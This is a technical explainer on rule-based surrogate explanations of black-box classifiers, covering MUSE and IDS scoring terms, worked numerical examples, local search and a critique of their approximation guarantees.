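The black box's answers on existing records show how it classifies people like those in the data, but often not which feature it relies on. In Verma and Gupta's example, a model predicts that two Californians, aged 27 and 31, will repay a loan and that two Texans, aged 21 and 22, will default. The rules "over 25" and "lives in California" fit these answers equally well. If the model uses only the state, the age rule has perfect fidelity on the data but misdescribes how the model decides. Querying the model about a 22-year-old Californian would distinguish the two rules.

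New inputs can also bring rare groups above the support threshold. Someone could copy the records of the 300 patients on the rare drug, make small changes to other features and have the black box label the copies. The group would then make up 600 of 33,300 records, which is enough for the drug to appear in a candidate.

Sometimes no suitable records exist. *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026) simulates patients to examine a chosen medical hypothesis, asks a language model about them, and fits a simple model to the answers. The explanation therefore covers only that hypothesis.

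Generated inputs can describe cases that could not occur. A program that draws each feature separately, as TREPAN does, may produce a retired 12-year-old. The black box will still label this person, but its training data contained nobody similar, so the label may be arbitrary. Rules that describe such cases take up space in a short explanation and can inflate the explanation's fidelity score. With equal numbers of real and generated cases, a fidelity of 80% on the real cases and 100% on the generated ones averages to 90%.

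Verma and Gupta added inputs of this kind, labelled by the model, to the data they learned rules from. On a basketball dataset, their method's fidelity rose from 72% to 89% on inputs drawn evenly from all possible values, but fell from 78% to 74% on real cases. Fidelity on real cases also fell on data about abalone, a shellfish, from 90% to 79%, but rose on forest data from 71% to 77%. They report that MUSE improved on only one of the ten datasets.

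In Liu and Yang's study, GPT-6 Astra invented all its own patients. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The flaws included hidden subgroups and reversed risk factors as well as jumps. But 15% of its checkable reports described problems that the researchers could not find in the model. Some of these may have been true only of the invented patients. A script written for the task, which searched conjunctions of up to three conditions, found all 24 planted flaws. The hidden subgroups contained 6% to 13% of patients, so neither result is much evidence about rarer behaviour.

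A sensible compromise is to start with real records, change one or two features at a time, and ask someone who knows the subject to discard impossible cases. The final fidelity figure should still come from real records the algorithm has not used.

### Finding readable features in images and text

For images, Lakkaraju and colleagues suggested using super-pixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike. A patch needs a name before a rule can use it across several pictures, because the same patch number might refer to sky in one photograph and a bed in another.

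In *GLARE*, Vasu and Mangannavar (2026) worked with explanations of a scene classifier that combine named objects, such as "bed" and "wall", from a vocabulary of 150. They note that a faithful explanation of this kind can run to thousands of rules, so they provide a database that people can question in plain language, for example about how many bedroom pictures contain both a bed and a wall. The best versions answered about 95% of 500 test questions correctly.

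*Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) takes its concepts and rules from an expert. Software detects which concepts are present in an image, and it can be wrong, so the method accounts for measured error rates when ranking the rules. *OCCAM* (2026) needs no fixed vocabulary. It proposes concepts for each image, removes them one at a time, and queries the classifier to see how its scores change. The edited images are generated inputs, so they too may look unlike the classifier's training images.

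For text, the simplest predicates are words. Moradi and Samwald give the example of a question about which singer's theme song was "When the Moon Comes Over the Mountain". The classifier classified it under mountains instead of people, and the word "mountain" was enough to reproduce the mistake. But the presence of particular words often does not capture what a classifier responds to. In Gao and colleagues' study, scorecards based on 16 words reached an average fidelity of only 71.7%, compared with 88.8% for 16 variables taken from inside the classifier. J-Miner names these internal variables after words, but they can be active when the word is absent. For example, "worse" was active for a text that called a film "soooo bad". Rules that joined at most five of the internal variables with "and", "or" and "not" averaged 86%.

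J-Miner needs access to the classifier's internals, which are unavailable in a true black box. Once the rules exist, a small language model can estimate the variables from the text alone. With these estimates, the scorecards agreed with the classifiers 91.1% of the time. However, the small model got all 16 variables right for only 18.4% of texts. It often reached the classifier's label from different evidence, so high fidelity did not mean it had recovered the classifier's reasons.

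In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) write the conditions of a decision set as ordinary sentences. For example, one rule predicts that a cancer patient will return to hospital if the disease was still unstable at discharge. A language model decides whether each rule applies to a text. Candidate rules come from mistakes instead of frequency counts. When a rule applies wrongly, a language model adds an exception, and when no rule catches a case, the model writes a new rule. A rare pattern can therefore become a candidate without meeting a support threshold. The program stores each rule's result for each text, so the number of calls to the language model grows with the number of candidates, not with the number of possible combinations of rules. Zhou and colleagues learned their rules from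 true labels, but in principle the same procedure could use a black box's answers.

*Pando* (2026) derives rules from a model's answers. One language model reads a sample of labelled queries and writes a decision rule, and another applies the rule to new inputs. This also tests whether the rule is worded clearly enough for someone else to use. Researchers have not agreed on how to choose predicates for text, and *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (2025) calls their ideal definition "less clear" than for categories or numbers. Its rules depend on which inputs a language model receives and which are left out.

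Conditions written as sentences are easy to read, but a language model that decides whether they hold is a second black box. If it has to decide whether a disease is "unstable", a wrong label may come from the rule or from the language model's reading of the notes. People can check a sample of its judgements by hand to find the source of the error.

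## Scoring a decision set for fidelity, clarity and size

There can be millions of candidate triples, so a program needs a score to choose the small set that makes the best explanation. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, methods for fitting surrogates usually combine a measure of fidelity with a penalty for complexity. MUSE also scores clarity, because a short and faithful set of rules can still confuse readers if the rules overlap or leave many people out.

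### The five terms and three limits of MUSE

Lakkaraju and colleagues compute five numbers for a set of triples (q, s, c), using a table of cases and the black box's labels for them:

- **Number of predicates** is the total number of tests in all the outer and inner conditions. Penalising it keeps the rules short.
- **Feature overlap** counts the features that appear in both an outer and an inner condition. Penalising it reserves some features for describing groups and others for describing how the black box labels them.
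- **Rule overlap** adds up, over all pairs of rules, the cases that satisfy both. Penalising it reduces the number of people who get more than one explanation.
- **Cover** is the number of cases that satisfy at least one rule. Rewarding it reduces the use of the default label.
- **Disagreement** adds up, over all rules, the cases that a rule covers but labels differently from the black box. Penalising it makes the explanation more faithful.

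Each term has a weight λ, which is zero or more. Apart from some constants, the score is

λ₄ × cover − λ₅ × disagreement − λ₃ × rule overlap − λ₂ × feature overlap − λ₁ × predicates

The published formula subtracts each penalty from a very large constant so that no term is negative. With 33,000 people, 1,000 candidate outer conditions and 1,000 candidate inner conditions, the constant for rule overlap is 3.3 × 10¹⁶. The constants do not affect which set scores best, but they do affect how useful the guarantees in the next section are. BETA, the 2017 method, uses the same score.

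The set must also stay within three limits that the user chooses. In their experiments, Lakkaraju and colleagues allowed at most 20 rules, seven predicates in any one condition and five different outer conditions (subspace descriptors). The limit of seven applies to outer and inner conditions separately, so a single rule can have 14 predicates. An explanation that used the limits in full would have five outer conditions and 20 inner ones, with 175 predicates to read. The limits therefore don't guarantee a short explanation, and the method relies largely on the penalty on predicates to keep it short.

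That penalty counts an outer condition again for every rule beneath it. The depression example from the first section has 31 tests on the page, four in the headings and 27 in the rules, but 59 when written out as ten triples. The predicate count therefore does not reflect the space that nesting saves.

Feature overlap compares every outer condition with every inner one, including those in other blocks. If five blocks all divide people by age and one inner rule also tests age, the count is five. In the depression example it is zero, because age and sex appear only in the outer conditions. The penalty makes explanations tidier but can hide details. If a black box treats smokers over 70 differently from other smokers over 50, a rule in the "50 or over" block can express this only by testing age again, which the penalty discourages.

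### Scoring three rules by hand

Suppose there are 100 people and two rules. Rule 1 covers 40 people and disagrees with the black box about four of them. Rule 2 covers 30 and disagrees about three. Ten people satisfy both rules, so cover is 40 + 30 − 10 = 60. Disagreement is 4 + 3 = 7. Rule overlap is 20 instead of 10 because the formula counts each pair of rules twice, once in each order.

Rule 3 has three predicates and covers 25 people, of whom 15 are new and 10 already satisfy rule 1. It disagrees with the black box about five people. Leaving feature overlap aside and setting every weight to 1, adding rule 3 changes the score by

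15 − 5 − 20 − 3 = −13

so the explanation is better without it. If the weight on rule overlap is 0.1, the change is

15 − 5 − 2 − 3 = +5

and rule 3 is worth adding. The two outcomes meet at a weight of 0.35, where adding the rule makes no difference.

If rules 1 and 2 also have three predicates each, the possible sets score as follows:

| Rules | Cover | Disagreement | Rule overlap | Predicates | Score, all weights 1 | Score, overlap weight 0.1 |
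|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 33 | 33 |
| 2 | 30 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 24 | 24 |
| 3 | 25 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 17 | 17 |
| 1 and 2 | 60 | 7 | 20 | 6 | 27 | 45 |
| 1 and 3 | 55 | 9 | 20 | 6 | 20 | 38 |
| 2 and 3 | 55 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 41 | 41 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 75 | 12 | 40 | 9 | 14 | 50 |

With equal weights, the best set consists of rules 2 and 3, although rule 1 scores highest on its own. A program that started with rule 1 and could only add rules would stop immediately, because adding either of the others lowers the score. With the lower overlap weight, the best set contains all three rules.

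An empty explanation scores zero, since it has no predicates, overlaps or disagreement. Cover is the only term that can raise the score when a rule is added, and it counts people even if the rule labels them wrongly. With equal weights, the gain in cover from a newly covered person with the wrong label cancels the loss for disagreement. More generally, a rule that covers n new people and is wrong about w of them changes the sum of these two terms by λ₄n − λ₅w, which is positive only if the error rate w/n is below λ₄/λ₅. To require an error rate below 20%, a user would make the weight on disagreement five times the weight on cover.

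### Harmless overlaps and conflicts

The overlaps in this example are all harmless because the overlapping rules have the same label. If rules 1 and 2 had different labels, at least one of them would be wrong about each of the ten people they share, but they make only seven errors between them. The same reasoning applies to rules 1 and 3, which share ten people and make nine errors. When the overlap weight is 1, MUSE still subtracts 20 points for each of these overlaps, as it would for a conflict. A conflict lowers the score more overall, because every person in it also adds at least one point of disagreement, but no choice of overlap weight can penalise conflicts alone.

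Siala and colleagues consider conflicting overlap the most worrying flaw in a decision set, and they test for it more strictly than MUSE does. MUSE counts the people in the data who satisfy two rules, so a count of zero does not rule out a future person who satisfies both. Siala and colleagues use a logic solver to check whether any possible case could satisfy both rules. Users can supply background facts so that the solver ignores impossible cases, such as an unemployed person with a salary above 50,000.

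Someone who satisfies k rules adds k(k − 1) to the MUSE count, so people who satisfy many rules have a large effect on it. Two rules add 2, three add 6 and five add 20. Lakkaraju and colleagues describe the measure in words as the number of rationales beyond one, which would add only 1, 2 and 4 in these cases. *Forest-ORE* (2024), a method for explaining random forests, counts each overlapping case once, however many rules it satisfies.

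### Why disagreement is not one minus fidelity

Fidelity is the share of cases on which the explanation and the black box agree. The formula for disagreement adds up errors rule by rule, as Lakkaraju and colleagues explained in 2017, so its total can differ from the number of remaining cases, even though the 2019 paper describes it as that number. If two rules are wrong about the same person, disagreement counts two errors. If two rules conflict and the tie-breaking function picks the right one, disagreement still counts the other rule's error. It never counts a wrong default label, because the default applies only to people whom no rule covers.

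The three rules show how much the two measures can differ. Suppose they all predict "depression", the default label is "healthy", and two of the people shared by rules 1 and 2 have the wrong label. Those two are counted twice, so rules 1 and 2 mislabel five different people and are right about the other 55 they cover. Suppose the black box labels 30 of the remaining 40 people "healthy" and 10 "depression". The default is right about the 30, so fidelity is (55 + 30)/100 = 85%. A reader might have inferred 93% from the disagreement of 7.

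Suppose we add rule 3 and all five of its errors are among the 15 people it newly covers. It corrects the default label for ten of them and replaces a correct default label with a wrong one for the other five. Fidelity therefore rises from 85% to 90%, but disagreement also rises, from 7 to 12.

Adding up errors rule by rule makes the search easier to analyse, since a rule adds the same amount of disagreement whatever other rules are in the set. Its effect on fidelity, however, depends on which rules already cover the same people and on the default label. For yes-or-no labels, *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (2024) uses a score that does count uncovered cases. It adds the share of false positives, the share of positive cases that no rule covers, and a penalty for each rule. In the example, adding rule 3 lowers the error part of this score from 15% to 10%.

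### The seven terms of IDS

IDS, the 2016 classifier from which MUSE developed, has no outer conditions and scores a decision set with a weighted sum of seven terms. Lakkaraju and colleagues use five of them to penalise the number of rules, the number of predicates, overlap between rules with the same label, overlap between rules with different labels, and the cases that each rule gets wrong. The other two reward each label that has at least one rule and each case that at least one rule labels correctly.

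| Property | IDS | MUSE |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | Penalty | Limit |
| Length of rules | Penalty on total predicates | The same penalty, and a limit on each condition |
| Rule overlap | Separate penalties for same and different labels | One penalty for both |
| Coverage | Reward for cases some rule gets right | Reward for cases some rule covers |
| Errors | Penalty, added up over rules | The same penalty |
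| Labels without a rule | Reward for each label that has one | Not scored |
| Outer conditions | None | Limit on their number, and a penalty for sharing features with inner conditions |

The IDS formula for overlap, as printed, also pairs each rule with itself, which would penalise a rule for every case it covers. This is probably a misprint, because Lakkaraju and colleagues use the same notation for a measure that they say is zero when no rules overlap. It could not be zero if each rule counted as overlapping with itself.

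Under the same assumptions as before, and counting each pair once, IDS with equal weights changes the score for rule 3 by

10 − 5 − 10 − 3 − 1 = −9

The ten points at the start are for the new people whom rule 3 labels correctly. The five mislabelled people add nothing for coverage and still subtract five points, so mistakes on new people now lower the score. The last point is the penalty for an extra rule. A user who doesn't mind harmless repetition can set the weight on same-label overlap to zero. The change in score is then +1, and conflicts can still carry a heavy penalty.

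### Replacing true labels with the black box's labels

When IDS explains a black box, its formulas stay the same, but a rule counts as "correct" when it agrees with the black box. A model that predicts diagnoses will usually make some mistakes however complex it is, because two patients with identical records can have different diagnoses. Most classifiers, however, always return the same label for the same input, so enough detailed rules could reproduce all of such a black box's answers on the table, provided the table contains every feature it uses. Any remaining errors then come from keeping the explanation short or from a candidate list that lacked the right conditions.

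With true labels, the reward for having a rule for each label encourages a rule for every disease in the records. With a black box's labels, the reward should apply only to diseases that the black box predicts. If the black box never predicts a rare cancer, any rule for that cancer would be wrong about everyone it covers, and a doctor would learn more from being told that the black box never predicts it. MUSE omits the reward, so its explanations may have no rule even for a label that the black box uses.

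### Removing one part of the IDS score at a time

Lakkaraju and colleagues removed parts of the IDS score in turn to test what each contributes. They used records of about 150,000 patients with one of six diseases. AUC measures how well a model ranks cases by how likely they are to have a given label. Guessing gives an AUC of 50, and a perfect ranking gives 100. In the table, overlap is the average share of patients who satisfy both rules in a pair.

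| Version | AUC | Overlap | Uncovered | Average rule length | Rules | Diseases with a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full score | 61.19 | 9% | 13% | 3.17 | 12 | 6 of 6 |
| No penalty for errors | 51.26 | 9% | 19% | 3.19 | 12 | 6 of 6 |
| No reward for correct coverage | 53.38 | 10% | 14% | 3.18 | 11 | 6 of 6 |
| No overlap penalties | 61.02 | 16% | 14% | 3.54 | 11 | 6 of 6 |
| No conciseness penalties | 63.64 | 4% | 13% | 6.88 | 14 | 6 of 6 |
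| No reward for each label | 59.28 | 1% | 15% | 3.09 | 10 | 5 of 6 |

Removing the penalties on rules and predicates lengthened the average rule from 3.17 to 6.88 predicates and raised AUC by about two and a half points. Overlap also fell, probably because longer rules cover narrower groups. A user who mainly wants to avoid conflicts might therefore prefer somewhat longer rules.

Removing the overlap penalties hardly changed AUC but raised overlap from 9% to 16%, so on this dataset the penalties made the rules clearer with almost no loss of accuracy. Without the reward for each label, myelofibrosis, a rare blood cancer, no longer had a rule, so someone reading that decision set would have had no description of which patients get this diagnosis.

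Surprisingly, the share of uncovered patients rose from 13% to 19% without the penalty for errors, although covering more people should then have incurred a smaller penalty. Lakkaraju and colleagues say that the penalty ensures coverage, but the reason is not obvious from the formula. They reported no margins of error, so the smaller differences may not mean much. The test also used true diagnoses, and they published no similar test for MUSE.

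### Choosing the weights

Only the ratios between the weights affect which set is best, so setting every weight to 100 gives the same ranking as setting every weight to 1. To tune MUSE, Lakkaraju and colleagues set aside 5% of the data and started every weight at 100. They then lowered the weights one at a time, keeping the others fixed, until the explanation failed a check on that data. Two checks required the rules to cover at least 95% of cases and no more than 5% of cases to satisfy more than one rule. The third was almost certainly meant to require agreement with the black box on at least 85% of cases, though its wording could be read as allowing the explanation to be wrong on 85%.

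This procedure works only if the first explanation passes the checks. In the three-rule example, equal weights give rules 2 and 3, which cover only 55% of people. Lowering the weight on overlap would raise coverage to 75%, but the published description has no instructions for when the first explanation fails.

The terms also have very different scales, because some count people and others count predicates. If each of the 100 people in the example stood for 330, there would be 33,000 people, about as many as in the depression data. With equal weights, rule 3 would then change the score by

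4,950 − 1,650 − 6,600 − 3 = −3,303

Rule length now makes almost no difference. To restore the original balance, the weight on predicates would have to be 330 times the others. Since tuning starts every weight at 100 and only lowers them, it would have to lower the others to about 0.3.

Filip and Kliegr (2019), in *PyIDS*, a faster version of the IDS software, note that the weights are hard for users to set because the terms differ in scale. Putting the terms on a common scale might help, but the original method does not do this. Their program lets users set limits on properties they can understand, such as the number of rules. It tries different weights, discards those that produce decision sets outside the limits, and keeps those with the highest AUC.

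Lakkaraju and colleagues tuned IDS in a similar way in 2016. They required at most 15 rules, an average length of at most ten predicates, overlap of at most 10%, at most 15% of cases uncovered, and a rule for every label. To explain a black box, it would be natural to maximise fidelity instead of AUC.

A poor choice of weights can leave most cases without a rule. In *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets*, Antony, Sankaran and colleagues (2026) chose IDS weights between 1 and 500 and tested the resulting rules on 12 datasets. The rules covered only 35% of test cases on average, and only 6% on one set of income data. Accuracy still averaged 82%, because the default label was often right about the rest. An explanation of a black box could similarly have high fidelity while its rules describe only a small part of what the black box does. IDS had covered 87% of the medical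 records with the 2016 tuning, so the low coverage may be due more to the weights than to the form of the score.

### Scores that are easier to set

Antony and colleagues replace most of the weights with thresholds. One of their two methods maximises coverage, subject to a minimum accuracy for each rule and upper limits on the number of rules, their length and their overlap. They measure overlap as the share of one rule's cases that another rule also covers. In the three-rule example, rules 1 and 2 are each 90% accurate and rule 3 is 80% accurate. Rule 1 covers 40% of the people rule 3 covers, and no other overlap exceeds 33%. If the user accepts 80% accuracy and 40% overlap, all three rules can stay, covering 75 people. If the user allows only 35% overlap, rules 1 and 3 cannot appear together, and the best choice is rules 1 and 2, which cover 60.

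On the 12 datasets, this method covered 97% of test cases on average, and a second method, which penalises average overlap instead of limiting it, covered 91%. Both methods produced rule sets that were about as large as those from IDS and slightly more accurate. Antony and colleagues used their rules to predict true labels, but the same thresholds could apply to agreement with a black box.

*An Active Approach for Model Interpretation* (2019) scores a decision set on its fidelity and number of rules, using a single weight that is easy to interpret. By default, an extra rule is worth adding if it raises fidelity by more than one percentage point. Rule 3 raised fidelity by five points, so it would qualify. The score doesn't penalise long rules or overlaps.

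Users can also choose a trade-off after seeing the options. *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that produces a range of surrogate decision trees. The method keeps a tree only if no similar tree is better on accuracy or explainability without being worse on the other. The same idea would work for decision sets.

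Such a range can include good options that a weighted sum would never select. Suppose three explanations have 5, 10 and 15 rules, with fidelities of 80%, 84% and 90%. The one with 10 rules may suit a reader who wants more than 80% fidelity but has no time to read 15 rules. But no fixed penalty per rule makes it the best of the three, because the penalty would have to be below 0.8 percentage points for it to beat the shortest explanation and above 1.2 for it to beat the longest.

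## Selecting rules by local search, and what the guarantees are worth

After a user sets the weights, a program has to find a decision set with a high score. With 6,000 candidate rules there are 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible sets, and finding the best one is NP-hard, so computer scientists don't expect any method to do it quickly in every case. IDS and MUSE instead use local search, which starts from a simple set and keeps making small changes that raise the score. Lakkaraju and colleagues guarantee at least 2/5 of the best possible score for IDS and about 1/5 for MUSE. Local search is a reasonable way to choose rules, but readers can learn almost nothing from these guarantees about how good the explanation is. The proof for MUSE also contains two errors. Published papers do not seem to have discussed these problems, but readers can check all of the problems by hand.

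### Diminishing returns

Both guarantees depend on a form of diminishing returns called submodularity. A score f is submodular if adding a rule x to a set B never helps more than adding it to a smaller set A inside B:

f(B ∪ {x}) − f(B) ≤ f(A ∪ {x}) − f(A)

Cover, the number of people who satisfy at least one rule, is an example. In the three-rule example from the previous section, rule 3 covers 25 people, ten of whom also satisfy rule 1. Rule 3 therefore adds 25 people to the cover if it is the first rule chosen, but only 15 if rule 1 is already in the set. Adding more rules to the set first can reduce rule 3's contribution further but can never increase it.

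The penalties fit the same pattern if the penalty for adding a rule stays the same or increases as the set grows. Rule 3 has no overlap penalty on its own, but a penalty of 20 when rule 1 is present. Its three predicates and five errors add the same penalty in any set. This is why the disagreement term counts errors rule by rule. If it counted each mislabelled person once, a second rule that was wrong about the same person would add no penalty, so the penalty for adding a rule's errors would shrink as the set grew.

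A weighted sum of submodular terms is submodular as long as no weight is negative. With equal weights, adding rule 3 to an empty set raises the score by 17, but adding it to a set containing only rule 1 lowers the score by 13. Because the score can fall when a rule is added, it is non-monotone, and non-monotone scores are harder to maximise.

### Smooth local search in IDS

IDS uses a method from *Maximizing non-monotone submodular functions* by Feige, Mirrokni and Vondrák (2009). They also describe a simpler version, which starts with the best single rule and adds or deletes one rule at a time, as long as each change raises the score by more than a tiny minimum. When no such change is left, it returns either the set it has built or the set of all the candidates it did not choose, whichever scores higher.

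In the three-rule example with equal weights, the simple search gets stuck at rule 1, which scores 33. Its complement, rules 2 and 3, happens to be the best set and scores 41. With thousands of candidates, the complement would be too large to be a useful explanation, but the proof requires comparing it with the set the search found.

Feige and colleagues proved that this search always reaches at least about 1/3 of the optimum, and their example shows that it can do that badly. The example has four points, with arrows from a to b, b to c, c to b and c to d, and the score is the number of arrows that lead out of the chosen points. The search can get stuck at a and b, which score 1, because adding or removing any one point doesn't raise the score. The optimum is 3, from choosing a and c.

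Smooth local search judges each candidate against many random sets instead of a single current set:

1. Start with an empty set A of favoured rules.
2. Draw random sets that include each rule in A with probability 2/3 and each other candidate with probability 1/3.
3. Use these sets to estimate how much each candidate changes the score on average.
4. Add a candidate to A if its average effect is above a threshold of 2/n² times the estimated optimum, where n is the number of candidates. Remove a rule from A if its effect is below minus that threshold. After each change, go back to step 2.
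5. When A stops changing, draw one more random set in the same way, and compare it with the set of all candidates outside A. Return the better one.

The averaging can change which rule looks best. At the start, each of the other rules is present with probability 1/3. Going by the scores in the previous section's table, rule 1 adds 33 if neither is present, 3 if only one is, and −27 if both are. Its average effect is therefore

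(4/9 × 33) + (4/9 × 3) + (1/9 × −27) = 13

The same calculation gives 14 for rule 2 and 7 for rule 3. Rule 1 scores highest on its own, but it overlaps with both of the others, so rule 2 comes out slightly ahead.

The expected score of the result is at least 2/5 of the optimum, minus a shortfall that shrinks as the number of candidates grows. However, the last step is hard to reconcile with the published explanations. With 1,000 conjunctions and six diseases, there are 6,000 candidate rules. The last step returns either a random set that includes each candidate with probability at least 1/3, which would have about 2,000 rules or more, or everything outside A. Lakkaraju and colleagues reported a set of only 12 rules for the medical data.

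Filip and Kliegr found a deterministic local search in the original IDS program alongside the smooth one. *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (2018) tested IDS with the deterministic search, using a setting that the IDS authors had recommended. The 12 rules may also have come from that search, in which case the 2/5 guarantee does not apply to them.

Randomness is also a drawback for explanations. Filip and Kliegr found that repeated runs of the smooth search can return "quite different solution sets", so two doctors could run the same program on the same black box and get different explanations of it.

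### The delete-and-exchange search in MUSE

Smooth local search cannot enforce limits such as "at most 20 rules". BETA and MUSE therefore use a search by Lee, Mirrokni and colleagues (2009), from *Non-monotone Submodular Maximization under Matroid and Knapsack Constraints*. If there are k limits, it works like this:

1. Start with the single rule that has the highest score.
2. Delete a rule if this raises the score.
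3. Bring in a new rule, dropping up to k old ones if necessary, if the new set respects the limits and has a higher score.
4. When no such change is left, set the chosen rules aside and repeat the search on the remaining candidates. After k + 1 rounds, return the best set found.

The search accepts a change only if it multiplies the score by at least 1 + δ/n⁴, where n is the number of candidate rules and δ is a small number the user picks. Without a minimum improvement, the search might take exponentially many tiny steps.

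Later rounds can find a better rule set when the first round starts badly. Suppose the only limit in the three-rule example is a maximum of two rules, so that k = 1 and there are two rounds. The first round starts with rule 1, which scores 33, and no addition, deletion or swap improves on it. The second round can use only rules 2 and 3. It starts with rule 2, which scores 24, then adds rule 3 and reaches the optimum of 41.

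Lee and colleagues guarantee a share of the optimum of at least

1/(k + 2 + 1/k + δ)

which is about 0.25 for one limit, 0.22 for two and 0.19 for three. The limits must be matroids. A matroid is a collection of allowed sets with two properties (and the empty set is always allowed). Removing rules from an allowed set always leaves an allowed set, and a smaller allowed set can always take in at least one new rule from any larger one. "At most 20 rules" is a matroid. A set of 12 rules can take in any rule it lacks from a set of 15 and still be within the limit.

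The proof for one limit is short enough to follow. Let B be the best allowed set, S₁ and S₂ the results of the two rounds, and B′ the part of B that is not in S₁. Since no small change improves S₁ or S₂, Lee and colleagues can show that, apart from the tiny minimum improvement,

2f(S₁) ≥ f(S₁ ∪ B) + f(S₁ ∩ B)

2f(S₂) ≥ f(S₂ ∪ B′) + f(S₂ ∩ B′)

This step needs the matroid property. It ensures that each rule of B could enter S₁ in exchange for at most one rule, and that no rule of S₁ has to make way for two different rules of B. Submodularity then gives

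f(S₁ ∪ B) + f(S₂ ∪ B′) ≥ f(S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ B) + f(B′)

f(B′) + f(S₁ ∩ B) ≥ f(B) + f(∅)

where ∅ is the empty set. Adding everything up shows that four times the better of the two scores is at least f(B), plus f(S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ B), f(S₂ ∩ B′) and f(∅). If none of these extra terms is negative, they can be dropped, and the better round has at least a quarter of the best score.

The search as printed in both the BETA and MUSE papers contains a slip. Lee and colleagues let an exchange add a rule without dropping any, which is how the set grows. The printed version requires every exchange to drop at least one rule from the current set. Because it starts with one rule, it could never return more than one if followed literally. The published explanations have several rules, so the program presumably worked as Lee and colleagues intended.

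### How large constants make the guarantees empty

The proofs of both guarantees require a score that is never negative, so IDS and MUSE subtract each penalty from a large constant. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020) do the same in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* and note that this does not affect the solution. But it does change the ratio of the score found to the best possible score, which is what the guarantees bound.

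In the three-rule example, the empty set, an explanation with no rules, scores 0 and the best set scores 41. If we add 959 to every score, the order stays the same, but the best set now scores 1,000 and the empty set scores 959, which is 95.9% of the optimum instead of 0%.

The constants in IDS are far larger. Its medical data had 150,743 patients. If Apriori found 1,000 conjunctions and all the weights are equal, the constants are:

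| Penalty | Constant | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between rules with the same label | 150,743 × 1,000² | 1.5 × 10¹¹ |
| Overlap between rules with different labels | 150,743 × 1,000² | 1.5 × 10¹¹ |
| Errors | 150,743 × 1,000 | 1.5 × 10⁸ |
| Number of rules | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Predicates, if the longest rule has ten | 10 × 1,000 | 10,000 |

The total is about 3 × 10¹¹, which is the score of the empty set. A perfect decision set could gain at most one point for each patient it labels correctly and one for each of the six diseases, or 150,749 points. The empty set therefore scores at least 99.99995% of the optimum, far above the guaranteed 40%.

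Terrible explanations can also meet the guarantee. Twelve rules that each covered every patient and were wrong about all of them would lose only about 14 million points and keep more than 99.99% of the optimum. Feige and colleagues also proved that tossing a coin to decide whether to include each candidate gives at least a quarter of the optimum on average. For IDS, this would mean a 25% guarantee for an explanation with about 3,000 random rules.

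In the previous section's MUSE example, the constant for rule overlap alone was 3.3 × 10¹⁶, while covering everyone adds at most 33,000 points. With equal weights, an explanation with no rules scores within one part in a trillion of the optimum.

Smaller constants would not solve the problem. In the IDS example, each conjunction covers at least 1% of patients, or 1,508 people, and appears in six candidate rules, one for each disease. If all six are in the set, five are wrong about each of these people, and each person falls into 15 overlaps between rules with different labels. These 5 + 15 = 20 points per person add up to a penalty of at least 30,160 points per conjunction, or about 30 million for all 1,000 conjunctions. The constants must at least offset this penalty, so the empty set would still score about 99.5% of the optimum. If both overlap weights are set to zero and the published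 constants are kept, the empty set scores 99.9% of the optimum.

Some of the published constants are too small. IDS subtracts the number of rules from the number of conjunctions, but 1,000 conjunctions and six labels give 6,000 possible rules, so this term is negative for any set of more than 1,000 rules. Larger constants would weaken the guarantee further.

The constants can also affect the smooth search itself, because the threshold for adding a rule to A depends on the optimum. With 6,000 candidates, the threshold is about 17,000 points:

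2 × 3 × 10¹¹ / 6,000² ≈ 17,000

A rule can achieve this only by correctly labelling, on average, about 17,000 patients whom no other rule in a random set labels correctly. These sets start with about 2,000 rules, so there are likely to be hardly any such patients. The set A would probably stay empty, and the search would return either a random third of the candidates or all of them.

A general guarantee also requires keeping the constants. Feige and colleagues point out that when scores can be negative, even determining whether any set scores above zero can take exponentially many evaluations. They suggest measuring scores relative to the lowest possible score. The guarantee then compares the selected set with the worst explanation that the candidate rules allow, which is not very informative for someone who wants a good one.

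### The limit on outer conditions

MUSE's limits on the number of rules and on the length of conditions are both matroids; the length limit only removes long candidates from the list. The limit on the number of different outer conditions is not a matroid, although Lakkaraju and colleagues claim that all three limits are.

Suppose an explanation may have only one outer condition. One allowed set has a single rule for smokers, and another has two rules for people over 50. It should be possible to add a rule from the larger set to the smaller one, but either rule would bring in a second outer condition. The same happens with the limit of five that Lakkaraju and colleagues used. If one set has five rules under five different outer conditions and another has six rules under a sixth, none of the six can be added to the first set. Lakkaraju and colleagues work through the proof for the limit on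 the number of rules and state that the other two limits "similarly" have the required properties.

This is more than a gap in the proof, because the search can fall below the promised share. Suppose the score counts only the people covered, so that no constants are needed, and the limits are 20 rules and one outer condition. All the useful rules cover different people:

- Four outer conditions each have two rules, which cover ten people each.
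- A fifth outer condition has 20 rules, which cover nine people each.

The search starts with a rule that covers ten people and adds the other rule in the same block, for a total of 20. Switching to the fifth outer condition would require dropping both rules to make room for one that covers nine people. Exchanges don't allow this, since dropping a single rule must be enough to satisfy each limit. Deleting a rule first would lower the score, so the round ends at 20.

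With three limits, the search runs four rounds, and each can get stuck in a different pair. The search then returns a set that covers 20 people, although the rules under the fifth condition cover 180. That is 11% of the optimum, below the guaranteed 19% or so. The search can also fall short with a limit of five outer conditions if it accepts small improvements first.

In a real explanation, it can therefore be hard for the search to replace a block of rules once it has built one. The search may fail to select a good set of outer conditions because the rules that use them are valuable only together.

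### The penalty for shared features

The other error in the MUSE proof concerns feature overlap, which compares every outer condition with every inner one. Consider three rules that test the following features:

| Rule | Outer condition | Inner condition |
|---|---|---|
| X | Age | Exercise |
| Y | Exercise | Insomnia |
| Z | Exercise | Tiredness |

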